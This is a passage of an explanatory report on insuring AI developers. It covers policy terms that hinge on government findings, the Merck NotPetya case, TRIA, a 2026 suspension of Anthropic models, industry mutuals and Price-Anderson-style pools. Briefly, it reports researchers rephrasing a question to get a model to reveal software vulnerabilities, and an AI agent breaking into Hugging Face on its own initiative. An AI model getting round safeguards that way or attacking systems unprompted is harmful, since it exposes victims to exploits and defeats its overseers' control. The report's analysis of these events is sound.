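According to CSIS, specialist products cap coverage at $25 million to $50 million per customer. That is ample for the bookkeeping firm but less than the $100 million the frontier developer wants.

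## Policy terms that depend on a government decision

An AI exclusion depends on whether AI contributed to a loss, which a claims investigator can often find out. Insurers also write terms that depend on what a government decides or announces, such as whether a foreign state was behind a cyberattack. These terms cause disputes even when the government makes its position public. A term based on the "covered frontier model" label would depend on a decision that the government may never reveal.

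### War exclusions and the Merck case

When the NotPetya malware struck in June 2017, the drug company Merck had property policies with limits of $1.75 billion above a $150 million deductible. They covered "all risks" of damage, including corrupted data and software, unless an exclusion applied. The malware entered through a server in Merck's Ukrainian office and infected about 10,000 machines within ninety seconds and eventually more than 40,000. Most of the insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for damage from "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its forces or its agents.

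The insurers had good evidence that a government was responsible. The White House blamed the Russian military in February 2018, and the insurers' own consultant, Kroll, concluded "with high confidence" that the attackers had very likely worked for Russia. Merck contested this, but the courts never had to settle the question. In December 2021 a New Jersey trial judge ruled that the exclusion applied only to traditional warfare, reasoning that insurers knew states launch cyberattacks and had not changed the wording.

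The New Jersey Appellate Division agreed in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023). By then eight insurers were still contesting about $699 million of cover. The court noted that an insurer must prove that an exclusion applies, and found that these insurers had not shown that NotPetya was "hostile" or "warlike" as the policy used those words.

The remaining insurers settled with Merck in January 2024, just before a hearing in the state's supreme court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends ‘Warlike’ Act Claim* (2024). Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024) reports that the terms are confidential. The case shows that an official attribution doesn't help an insurer whose exclusion describes a different kind of event. It is weaker evidence about newer exclusions,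 which mention cyberattacks expressly.

### When no government names the attacker

In August 2022, Lloyd's of London ordered clearer wording in its standalone cyber policies. Since 31 March 2023, these policies have had to exclude losses from war. They must also exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities, according to the law firm Browne Jacobson. Lloyd's wanted to limit accumulation risk, which Turk (2024) calls systemic risk in *State backed cyber attack wordings*. A policy could therefore still cover a spy agency's theft of one company's designs, but it probably would not cover an attack that shut down a country's power grid.

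An insurer that relies on such a clause has to establish who was behind the attack. The market's first model clauses, published in 2021, gave most weight to attribution by the government of the country where the affected computers were. Until that government attributed the attack, the insurer could rely on a reasonable inference about who was responsible and withhold payment. If the government took unreasonably long or never attributed the attack, the insurer had to prove its case with other evidence. Mallesons' *Lloyd’s of London announces cyber-attack insurance exclusions* likewise says that the burden of proof falls on the insurer when no government attributes the attack.

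Later model clauses gave official attribution less weight, and some left it out. The LMA, the association of Lloyd's underwriters, publishes a list of clauses it has assessed as compliant. Simmons & Simmons' *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* notes that insurers now use many versions of the exclusion. Two companies hit by the same attack could therefore get different coverage decisions from their insurers.

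Governments sometimes have good reasons not to name an attacker, since doing so can expose an intelligence source. Under the 2021 clauses, their silence delays the payment but does not settle the dispute. AI may make it harder for the insurer to show that a state backed an attack. Investigators can treat unusual skill as a sign of state backing, but that inference is weaker if an ordinary criminal can get the same skill from a model like Mythos.

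### Terrorism cover that waits for a certificate

A government decision plays a larger role in the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA), which Congress passed in 2002. The Act requires insurers to offer terrorism cover in many types of commercial policy and commits the government to pay part of the largest losses. The Act applies only to an "act of terrorism" that the Treasury secretary has certified, after consulting the homeland security secretary and the attorney general. It sets no deadline for certification, and no court can review the decision.

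To qualify, an act must be violent or dangerous, cause damage in the United States (with some exceptions, such as US aircraft abroad), and be part of an effort to coerce the population or the government. The secretary cannot certify an act that costs property and casualty insurers $5 million or less. The government pays nothing unless insured losses from certified acts exceed $200 million in a year. Each insurer then bears a deductible of 20 percent of its previous year's premiums for the types of insurance the Act covers, plus 20 percent of its losses above that. The government pays the other 80 percent until the combined losses of government and insurers reach $100 billion in a year.

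An insurer with $1 billion in such premiums has a deductible of $200 million. If it owes $700 million after an attack, the government pays 80 percent of the $500 million above the deductible, or $400 million, and the insurer bears the other $300 million. Without a certificate, the insurer bears all $700 million.

The Treasury has never certified an event as an act of terrorism, not even the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013. The lack of a certificate can help a business that declined terrorism cover. Its ordinary policy typically excludes certified acts, so if the secretary certifies nothing, the exclusion does not apply and the policy may pay. If an attack cost insurers $50 million, a certificate would trigger that exclusion but would bring insurers no federal money.

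TRIA would probably not cover many AI losses. The Treasury has included standalone cyber policies in the programme since 2016, but the Act excludes professional liability, which may rule out many of the technology errors and omissions policies that developers hold. A ransomware gang that used AI only for profit would lack the motive the Act requires. The break-in at Hugging Face would not qualify either, because the Act covers only acts "committed by an individual or individuals" and an AI agent carried out that attack on its own initiative.

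### Orders that stop a business

A government can also cause a loss by ordering a business to stop. Property policies usually cover lost income only when it results from physical loss or damage. In October 2020 a federal judge in Georgia ruled that the governor's COVID-19 emergency order had not caused "physical loss of" a restaurant's dining rooms. Hunton's *Georgia Court Says “Au Revoir” to Henry’s Louisiana Grill’s COVID-19 Business Interruption Claim* calls that reading unusually narrow. Many property policies also have "civil authority" cover for orders that block access to a building, but this cover generally requires damage to other property nearby.

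Cyber policies are more promising because they can pay for lost income even when there is no physical damage. But they often exclude losses caused by government action. Narrow exclusions apply to the seizure, confiscation or destruction of computer systems by official order, while broad ones apply to any loss arising out of an act of a public authority.

### Would insurance have paid for the June shutdown?

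On 12 June 2026, export controls led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all its customers. Suppose an American software company had built a code-checking service on Fable that earned it $30,000 a day, and had a cyber policy that pays for lost income after a 12-hour waiting period. The models were unavailable for 19 days, so the waiting period would reduce the company's claim by only $15,000.

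The policyholder would find it harder to show that the policy covers this kind of interruption. Masters, a partner at the law firm Hunton, writes that many cyber and technology errors and omissions policies cover system failures at a supplier. But a policy may define a system failure as an unplanned outage, and Anthropic turned the models off deliberately. Its computers were working and its other models stayed available.

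The company could argue instead that a security failure had caused the shutdown. According to media reports cited in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026), Amazon researchers had got Fable to reveal software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and the export controls followed. However, such cover is normally meant for network break-ins, and nobody had broken into Anthropic's network. If the company reached Fable through another firm's software, the insurer might also deny that Anthropic was the company's supplier. According to a LexBlog post, insurers often contest supplier-failure claims by asking how "direct" the relationship is.

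The government-action exclusion would come next. The order barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to disable the models for everyone to ensure compliance. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* explains that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality. An American customer could therefore argue that Anthropic, not the government, had cut it off, and add that nobody had seized or confiscated anything. These arguments are decent against a narrow exclusion but would probably fail against a broad one, since Anthropic acted only because of the order. A German customer would have a weaker case under either exclusion, because the order was aimed at foreign users.

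Even a successful claim would pay much less than 19 days of income, because a policyholder has to take reasonable steps to limit its loss. Suppose the company needed three days to move to another model and then recovered two-thirds of its income. It would lose $90,000 in those three days and $160,000 over the other 16. After deducting the waiting period, the insurer would owe $235,000. The insurer might also dispute the figure of $30,000 a day, because Fable had come out that same month and the company would have only a few days of earnings to show.

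Under ordinary policy wording, most customers would probably have recovered nothing. No insurance claim over the shutdown appears to be public, and no insurer seems to have said whether it would pay one. The closest market comment came in September, when the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM listed an outage at a critical AI provider among four loss scenarios. Hinton (2026) points out in *One AI Failure, Four Policies* that they did not say which policy would pay. Phillips (2026) complains in *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot* that many cyber insurers avoid mentioning AI in their policies, which leaves such cases open to interpretation.

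An insurer could remove the doubt by expressly covering government suspensions, but then every policyholder using the suspended model would claim at once. If 400 policyholders each lost as much as the software company, the insurer would owe $94 million because of a single letter. It would also struggle to estimate how often such letters arrive. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the June directive came before the government's classified testing could have started, so knowing the threshold would not have helped to predict it.

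### The "supply chain risk" designation

Earlier that year, on 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had directed his department, now also called the Department of War, to give Anthropic a different kind of designation, as a supply chain risk. Anthropic had refused to let the department use its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons. The label was public, but the law allows the government to withhold much of its reasoning for such a finding.

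The department relied on two statutes. One, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets it exclude suppliers from contracts for sensitive military systems and limit what it discloses about its reasons. Limiting disclosure also restricts review of the decision. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, covers federal purchasing more widely. It normally entitles the supplier to notice and a chance to respond, but the government can withhold underlying information to protect national security. The supplier can challenge the decision in the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, where the government can show the judges classified evidence without showing it to the supplier. Mayer Brown (2026) notes that Anthropic had to sue in two courts because of these differences.

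Courts reached opposite results on the two designations. In California, a federal judge blocked the first in March and ruled in August that it was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In Washington, the appeals court refused in April to suspend the second. The department reaffirmed that designation in June, and the court upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority said the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude to stop it from performing national security functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

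The Pentagon can therefore still keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. A contractor that had to replace Claude would be unlikely to succeed in a claim under supplier-failure cover, because Claude never stopped working.

The litigation also shows that a designation can be an unstable policy term. Suppose a cyber policy excluded losses involving "any supplier designated a national security risk by a US agency", and a customer of Anthropic suffered a loss on 1 September. The customer could cite the California ruling from four days earlier, and the insurer could cite the other designation, which was still in force. If the full appeals court later struck that one down too, they could dispute whether the exclusion had ever applied. A careful insurer would specify whether the term depends on the government's decision on the day of the loss or the final outcome in court.

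### A policy term that nobody can prove

Even the fact that a model has been designated a covered frontier model may be secret. An insurer that copied the executive order's label into a policy might therefore be unable to enforce that term. No insurer is publicly known to exclude or surcharge "covered frontier models" by that name.

Suppose the developer in the opening case buys its $100 million policy, criminals misuse its model, and the victims win $60 million in court. The insurer suspects that the model was covered, but the developer either doesn't know or isn't allowed to say, and the government refuses to release the finding. A policyholder usually has to show that a loss falls within the basic cover, while the insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies, so the result could depend on whether the insurer put the term in the basic cover or in an exclusion.

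| Policy term | Who would normally have to prove the model's status | Result if nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| Excludes losses from covered frontier models | Insurer | Insurer pays the claim |
| Covers only models that are not covered frontier models | Developer | Insurer pays nothing |
| Adds $2 million to the premium if the model is covered | Insurer | Insurer cannot collect the $2 million |
| Pays the developer if a designation delays its release | Developer | Insurer pays nothing |

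The first two terms are meant to serve the same purpose but produce opposite results. A court might decline to enforce the second as the insurer intended, either by treating it as a disguised exclusion or by interpreting its ambiguity against the insurer that wrote it.

The US Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011). The Navy had cancelled a contract for a stealth aircraft and wanted $1.35 billion back from two manufacturers, who said that the government had withheld stealth technology they needed. The courts could not test that defence without exposing military secrets. The Supreme Court left the parties where they were on the day they filed suit, so neither could collect from the other. If a judge did the same in an insurance dispute, the insurer would keep its money because it had not yet paid the claim. But the Court based its decision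 on its powers over government contracts, and two private companies have not chosen to work with state secrets in the way the manufacturers had.

The difficulty of proof also affects the price. In the earlier example of developers who each want $500 million of cover, one in five has a designated model. The expected yearly loss is $20 million for a designated developer and $5 million for any other. An insurer that excluded designated models and charged everyone $5 million would lose money if it could prove the designation in only half of the cases. It would still pay half of the designated developers' losses, or $10 million each on average, which would bring its average cost per developer to $6 million. The undesignated developers would pay at most $7 million, so the insurer would have to prove the designation in at least a quarter of cases to keep them as customers.

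An insurer could avoid the problem by using facts that both sides can see. It could exclude a model by name or tie a surcharge to the developer's published capability rating. For an interruption policy, it could use the date a model becomes unavailable. These terms would match the government's finding less closely, but a court could apply them.

### Renewal and late notice

Most commercial policies last a year, and an insurer usually cannot add an exclusion until renewal. By then, a developer might need cover more because of something the government has just found. Many liability policies cover only claims made during the policy year, so a new exclusion could remove cover for a model released under the old policy. The developer can often protect itself by notifying the insurer of circumstances that may lead to a claim. But the notice generally must describe the problem, which the developer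 may be unable to do if the finding is classified.

Secrecy can also make a policyholder late in notifying its insurer. Anthropic (2026) says in its appeal brief that it received letters about the designation on 4 March but did not receive the department's formal determination of 3 March until 19 March. If a policy required notice within ten days of a government determination, the deadline could have passed before Anthropic had the document. Miller (2026) reports in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* that the company also complained that the government should have told it sooner about the June reaffirmation. Many American states let an insurer refuse a late claim only if the delay harmed the insurer, but Masters notes that the law varies by state. A safer clause would count the notice period from when the policyholder has received the finding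 and is free to report it.

Terrorism insurers already write policies that allow for a possible change in the law. The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, last renewed in 2019, expires on 31 December 2027, so one-year policies sold during 2027 will outlast it unless Congress extends it again. Insurers have prepared for earlier expiry dates with conditional exclusions, which take effect only if the Act's programme ends, as it did for 12 days in January 2015. An AI insurer could write a similar clause that takes effect when the government publishes its framework, since publication would be a public event with a clear date.

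### What directors tell investors

A secret finding could also lead to claims against a developer's directors. Suppose the directors know that the government is likely to delay a new model for three months, but tell investors that the release is on schedule. If the share price falls when the delay becomes public, shareholders may sue. Even if the directors could not disclose the finding, they could have said that government review might delay the release instead of making a confident forecast.

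General warnings of this kind may not be enough if the risk has already materialised. Investors had reason to ask about the risk after June, because the government had by then acted against Anthropic twice in the year the company planned to go public. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company's October 2026 prospectus warned of rising costs for directors' and officers' insurance.

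Directors' and officers' policies usually pay to defend such a suit, but a broad AI exclusion like W. R. Berkley's could remove that cover. The insurer might also refuse to pay, arguing that the directors knew about the finding when they applied for cover. Neither the shareholders nor the insurer could easily prove this without the classified record. The directors could also struggle to defend themselves without the record if it would show that they learned of the finding only after they spoke to investors.

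## The cover AI developers hold, and who could carry the largest losses

The developer in the opening case wants $100 million of cover, which is not much for a frontier developer. Criddle and Harris (2025) reported in *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks with help from the broker Aon. According to Insurance Journal, another source said the figure was significantly lower, but all the sources agreed that the cover fell far short of what OpenAI might lose in court.

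### What Anthropic told investors

In the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026 for a stock market listing, Anthropic warns that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that Anthropic doubts whether one insurer, or even the whole industry, would have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not a forecast. But Aon's Kevin Kalinich made a similar point a year earlier, when he said that insurers lacked "enough capacity" for model providers.

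Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors, according to Sellers. The insurers' share, if any, does not appear to be public. CSIS describes the settlement as coming from Anthropic's balance sheet, while the Financial Times said only that the company was partly using its own funds.

The prospectus also discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to pay someone else's legal costs and damages with no limit on the amount. Developers commonly give them to business customers in case a copyright owner sues over a model's output. If 1,000 customers each faced a $5 million claim, the developer would owe $5 billion.

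*OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits* (Dey, 2025) reports that OpenAI has considered setting up a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. A captive can set money aside for claims and buy reinsurance. But without reinsurance it transfers no risk, because OpenAI's investors would bear every loss.

Investors have far more money at stake in AI than insurers do. Anthropic (2026) announced in November that its public offering had closed, with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each for about $93.5 billion. At that price the company was worth $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). US property and casualty insurers held about $1.1 trillion of capital at the end of 2024, and that money backs every home, car and business policy they sell.

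| Sum | Amount |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's reported cover, October 2025 | Up to $300 million (disputed) |
| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5 billion |
| Global cyber insurance premiums, 2024 | Nearly $15 billion |
| Shares sold in Anthropic's public offering | $93.5 billion |
| Capital of all US property and casualty insurers, end of 2024 | About $1.1 trillion |
| Anthropic's value at the offering price | $1.5 trillion |

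Shareholders will take a risk that insurers refuse because shareholders also get a share of the profits. An insurer earns the same premium however well the developer does.

### Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

A company can lose no more than it owns. Suppose a developer with $20 billion of assets has a 1 percent yearly chance of causing $100 billion of harm. Full cover would cost at least $1 billion a year. Without insurance, a catastrophe would bankrupt the developer, so its own expected loss is only $200 million a year. It would pay at least five times that amount for cover that mostly benefits the victims.

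The developer also has too little reason to prevent the harm. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a safeguard costs $500 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 0.2 to 0.1 percent. Society benefits because the safeguard prevents $1 billion of expected harm a year. But a developer worth $20 billion can lose no more than that, so the safeguard reduces its expected losses by only $20 million a year.

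Shareholders of the most valuable developers should want the same safeguard even without insurance. If a catastrophe would wipe out a company worth $1.5 trillion, the safeguard saves them $1.5 billion a year. But their incentive is too small when the possible harm is much larger than the company's value. If the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and the safeguard costs $5 billion a year, the safeguard saves society $10 billion a year but still saves shareholders only $1.5 billion.

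A developer's share price would collapse after a catastrophe, so a high price beforehand doesn't mean that victims would be paid. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the prospectus that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October but had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power. Suppliers might compete with victims for whatever money was left.

These calculations assume that developers care only about money. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that, as a public benefit corporation, the company has to balance its shareholders' interests with those of people its conduct affects. That duty may make Anthropic more careful than a developer that cares only about money. But the prospectus warns that holding back a model for more testing could hurt the company's competitive position.

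A law could require developers to carry insurance, as most US states require of drivers, but requiring more cover than anyone sells would amount to a ban. For losses too large for private insurers, Trout and colleagues suggest other ways to pay, including a mutual for frontier developers, catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and a government backstop.

### An industry mutual

A mutual is an insurer owned by its policyholders. US nuclear operators founded one in 1980, after the Three Mile Island accident, and it now insures every US nuclear power plant.

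Suppose five AI developers form a mutual. Each pays $1 billion a year and promises up to $5 billion more if the fund runs out. After three years without claims, the mutual has $15 billion in cash and can call on another $25 billion. One member then causes a $30 billion loss. The mutual spends its cash and asks each member for $3 billion. If the member that caused the loss is bankrupt, the other four pay $3.75 billion each.

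In a mutual with only five members, each bears about a fifth of every loss, whereas an ordinary insurer spreads a claim over thousands of policies. The members' risks are also linked, since one jailbreak might work on all their models. And a disaster could reduce the value of every AI company just when the mutual needed its members to pay.

Even so, a fifth of a loss is much easier to survive than all of it, and the mutual can build its fund over many years without large losses and buy reinsurance. Its members also understand the technology better than outside underwriters do. But they may be reluctant to explain their safeguards to competitors, and competition law limits what they can share.

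A mutual would not solve the problem of hidden designations. If members cannot tell each other whether their models are over the government's threshold, they will probably all pay similar rates. Developers with safer models would then subsidise those with riskier ones and might leave, as in the earlier example of developers who wanted $500 million of cover. Compulsory membership would stop them from leaving but would not end the subsidy.

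### Catastrophe bonds for AI

Catastrophe bonds, which some cyber insurers already use, would bring in money from outside the industry. Suppose the mutual sold $5 billion of three-year bonds and paid investors 10 percent a year above a safe interest rate. The extra interest would cost it $500 million a year, and it could use the $5 billion to pay claims if a catastrophe defined in the bonds' terms happened.

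A catastrophe is harder to define for AI than for hurricanes. A storm's wind speed is known within days, but a court may need longer than three years to decide what a developer owes. The bond could instead pay when an independent firm estimated that a cyberattack had cost insurers more than $20 billion. That would be quicker, but the bond might pay when the developers owed nothing, or fail to pay when they owed a great deal. A bond that paid only if a "covered frontier model" caused the loss would have the same problem of proof as an insurance policy with that condition.

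Bond investors can't see the classified results either. They might suspect that developers were selling the bonds because they knew something alarming, and demand more interest. One advantage of the bonds is that investors can lose only what they put in, and a pension fund can limit AI bonds to a small part of its portfolio. But many investors buy catastrophe bonds because hurricanes do not usually affect the stock market, and an AI disaster might.

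The size of the catastrophe bond market is another limit. Investors held somewhat more than $50 billion of these bonds, of all kinds, in 2025, so AI bonds could probably cover a few billion dollars of losses, but not hundreds of billions.

### How the Price-Anderson Act works

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is the main precedent for sharing liability across an industry. Private insurers at the time would offer only $60 million of cover for a nuclear plant. Congress added $500 million of government money and capped total liability at $560 million. Congress later replaced most of the government's share with a pool that the operators fund. In 2024 it extended the Act through 2065.

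**Liability.** The operator's insurance pays even if a supplier or contractor caused the accident. Under this arrangement, called channelling, victims do not have to work out which company was at fault before they can be paid. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", operators also lose most of their usual legal defences, and victims mainly have to prove that the accident harmed them. This strict liability depends on a government finding, which the NRC declined to make after Three Mile Island.

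Nuclear plant owners must buy $500 million of private liability insurance for each reactor site, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

If a nuclear accident costs more than $500 million, every reactor operator in the country contributes to a retrospective pool, whoever caused the accident. Environmental Law Reporter's *Atomic Energy Act (including the Price-Anderson Act)* describes these payments as deferred premiums, because operators owe them only after an accident. An operator owes at most about $158 million per reactor, plus a 5 percent surcharge if claims and legal costs exceed the pool. It pays no more than about $24.7 million per reactor in any year.

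The Nuclear Regulatory Commission caps nuclear operators' liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry (Congressional Research Service, 2025). With about 95 reactors in the pool, the cap is now just over $16 billion. Congress has promised to consider further compensation above that amount but has not set aside any money.

| Layer | Amount | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | First $500 million | Insurers |
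| Retrospective pool | About $15.8 billion more | All reactor operators |
| Above the cap | No fixed amount | Taxpayers, if Congress agrees; otherwise victims bear the loss |

If a nuclear accident cost $10 billion, insurers would pay $500 million and operators the other $9.5 billion, or $100 million per reactor over five years. If it cost $30 billion, victims would depend on Congress for almost $14 billion.

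Insurers covered the roughly $71 million in claims and legal costs after Three Mile Island. The pool has never had to pay, so nobody knows how well the system would work after a much larger accident.

### Does a cap subsidise the risk?

Critics say the cap is an unjustified subsidy, because the industry does not pay the full cost of a major accident. Supporters reply that victims can count on money that ordinary lawsuits might deliver more slowly or not at all. The American Nuclear Society's *Position Statement #54* adds that a single federal court hears all the claims, which speeds up payment.

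Both sides have a point, and which matters more depends on how much the developer could pay without a cap. If a developer with $20 billion of assets causes $100 billion of harm, bankruptcy limits what victims can collect to $20 billion. A shared pool capped at $50 billion would let them collect $50 billion instead. But if the developer could have paid $80 billion by itself, the same cap would cost victims $30 billion. A law could avoid this by making the developer pay from its own assets once the pool is empty.

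A pool also weakens each member's reason to take care. A company with one nuclear reactor pays only about 1 percent of the pool's share of an accident it causes. A company with many reactors pays more, but other operators still pay most of that share. Because operators pay for each other's accidents, they have a strong reason to watch one another, but they need to know what to look for.

AI developers could afford a pool of the same size. Five developers could raise $16 billion by contributing $3.2 billion each, which is about 2.4 percent of what Anthropic had on hand in October. Who should belong to the pool is less clear. Every nuclear operator has a public licence, but billing the developers of "covered frontier models" would reveal which companies they were. Congress could instead base membership on a public threshold such as California's, which depends on computing power and revenue.

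It is also less obvious where to channel the liability. A nuclear operator controls its plant, but a model's developer does not choose the permissions each customer gives an AI agent. If the developer always paid, deployers would have less reason to be careful. And if someone downloads an open model and removes its safeguards, the developer cannot control how they use it.

### A tower with the government at the top

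Insurers often combine several sources of money in a tower, where each layer pays only when the one below it has run out. Trout and colleagues think towers for businesses using AI could reach billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers cooperate. They consider the other mechanisms necessary for the largest risks, such as biological weapons, the collapse of critical infrastructure and loss of control over AI.

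The amounts in the following tower are invented, but they show how the mechanisms could fit together if a developer caused $80 billion of harm:

| Layer | Size | Who pays | Share of an $80 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deductible | $1 billion | The developer | $1 billion |
| Ordinary insurance | $4 billion | Insurers and reinsurers | $4 billion |
| Mutual | $10 billion | All members, from premiums already paid | $10 billion |
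| Catastrophe bonds | $5 billion | Investors | $5 billion |
| Retrospective pool | $30 billion | All developers, after the loss | $30 billion |
| Backstop | $50 billion | Taxpayers | $30 billion |

A $3 billion loss would stay within the first two layers. A $150 billion loss would exhaust the whole tower and leave $50 billion of victims' losses uncompensated.

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a layered backstop of this kind, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, and introduce it in stages. The backstop would cover only catastrophic losses that hit many companies at once and that private insurers cannot absorb. CSIS also proposes a national database of AI incidents, which it regards as the cheapest of its recommendations and the one the others depend on. That suggests collecting the data first and committing public money once there is better evidence of how much loss private insurers can absorb.

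CSIS also mentions the terrorism programme as a model, but the terrorism and nuclear laws divide losses differently. Suppose an AI failure costs $10 billion. Under terms like those for terrorism, with a combined insurer deductible of $2 billion, the government would pay 80 percent of the remaining $8 billion, or $6.4 billion. Under nuclear terms, the industry's pool would pay first, and the government would owe nothing. The nuclear model better suits developers that can afford large contributions. It would help a hospital's cyber insurer less, because the insurer may be unable to show that any developer was liable for an attack.

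Another American law, the SAFETY Act of 2002, limits the liability of companies that sell anti-terrorism products approved by the Department of Homeland Security. CSIS favours a similar federal qualification framework for AI. Developers would then have to meet a standard to have their liability limited.

Taxpayers would take on a risk that is hard to value. If the yearly chance of a loss that used up the whole $50 billion government layer were 0.2 percent, the expected cost would be $100 million a year. A private insurer that had to hold $50 billion of capital and earn 8 percent on it would charge about $4 billion a year. The government can provide the cover for less because it can borrow after a disaster instead of holding the money in advance. But if it charged developers nothing, it would be giving them cover that would cost about $4 billion a year to buy privately.

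Waiting until after a catastrophe to prepare a government backstop could also add to the losses. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew their cover. After September 11, the loss of terrorism insurance halted construction projects and grounded aircraft. A backstop that Congress had already prepared could limit the wider economic loss, even if it had never collected enough premium to pay for the direct damage.

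Unlike the parties covering the other layers, the government can see the classified test results, so it could in principle charge a developer more for a designated model. But anyone who saw the premium might be able to work out the designation, so the government would have to keep the premium secret too or charge everyone the same.

### Harm that nobody could compensate

Insurance cannot cover some of the harms that worry AI developers, however large the tower. Anthropic's prospectus refers to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and if AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to pay or to receive a payment. A larger backstop would not help, and a developer's expected liability for extinction is zero however likely extinction is.

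The law could still make developers pay for creating such a risk when a smaller accident reveals it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who co-wrote *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, has proposed that courts award punitive damages when an accident could have been much worse. Suppose an AI agent causes $100 million of damage, and experts conclude that the same failure had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion. The court would add $1 billion for the harm that did not happen. A developer that expected such awards would have a reason to prevent the worst outcomes, and an insurer could price the awards because they would come from accidents that people survive.

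This depends on a smaller accident happening first and on experts being able to agree on the probability. One side might easily tell a jury that the probability was 1 in 100 and the other that it was 1 in 1 million, which would put the extra damages anywhere between $1 million and $10 billion.

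## Whether insurers could oversee AI developers

An insurer that had to pay such awards would have a financial reason to make the developer careful, and it could write safety requirements into the policy. Some legal scholars think insurers could do much of a safety regulator's work this way. Others think insurance mostly makes policyholders less careful, and that insurers' safety efforts at best offset this effect.

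### The argument over regulation by insurance

Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) make the best-known case for insurers as regulators in *Outsourcing Regulation*. They argue that insurers often have better information about risk than government agencies and courts, and stronger reasons to use it. An insurer loses money if it predicts accidents badly, while an agency's staff usually earn the same salary either way.

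An insurer can charge careful customers less, refuse to cover applicants who won't adopt a required safety measure, and inspect customers' premises. Pollution insurers, for example, send engineers to examine landfills. Baker and Swedloff, in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, also count research, education and dealings with public regulators among insurers' regulatory activities.

Insurers may also pay for precautions that mostly benefit other people. In a summary of their article for the Cato Institute, Ben-Shahar and Logue give the example of Lojack, a transmitter that helps recover stolen cars. If thieves know some cars have one, they may steal fewer cars overall. A single owner gets little of that benefit, but an insurer with many customers in the area gets much of it. Insurers often cut premiums by 20 percent for owners who install the device.

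The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, whose 2022 critique Trout discusses, think such examples are exceptions. They see insurers' oversight as mostly damage control rather than regulation, because it only reduces the extra harm that insurance itself causes. Suppose a chemical plant causes $50 million of expected harm a year and then buys liability insurance. The plant takes less care because someone else now pays, and the expected harm rises to $60 million. The insurer's inspections bring it down to $55 million, but the plant's neighbours are still worse off than before it bought insurance.

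They also point out that competition discourages insurers from investing in safety. If an insurer spends $1 million teaching a customer to prevent accidents, the customer becomes less risky to insure, and a rival that spent nothing can offer it a lower premium. An insurer may also be sued if its safety advice is bad.

Insurers do sometimes prevent harm as well as limit it. Trout cites a US study of drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and monitoring made them 30 percent safer still. But a car insurer can record speed and braking on every trip, and few companies face risks that are as easy to measure.

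### When insurance reduces harm

In a December 2025 paper, Trout tries to explain when insurers succeed. Insurance has a net regulatory effect if insurers' loss prevention reduces harm by more than moral hazard increases it. In the chemical plant example, the insurer would have to bring the expected harm below $50 million.

Trout works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance. He says he finished the research before joining and that AIUC did not fund it. The policy he recommends would send most of the business to an industry mutual, not to a firm like AIUC. Still, his employer benefits if lawmakers see insurance as a safety measure, which is a good reason to check the historical cases he relies on.

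His framework begins with how careful the company was before it bought insurance. A company that pays for all the harm it causes, and judges the risks correctly, will already have taken every precaution worth its cost. An insurer can improve on those precautions only if something has distorted the company's decisions.

Frontier developers could not pay for a catastrophe, which distorts their incentives. Trout finds several other distortions. Developers are racing for market share, so each has a reason to skip safety work that would delay a release. They may also expect the government to rescue them after a disaster. Young companies tend to neglect rare dangers, and the developer most willing to race ahead is probably the one that most underestimates those dangers. A serious accident would damage the whole industry's reputation, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did for nuclear power, but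 each developer would rather let the others pay to prevent it.

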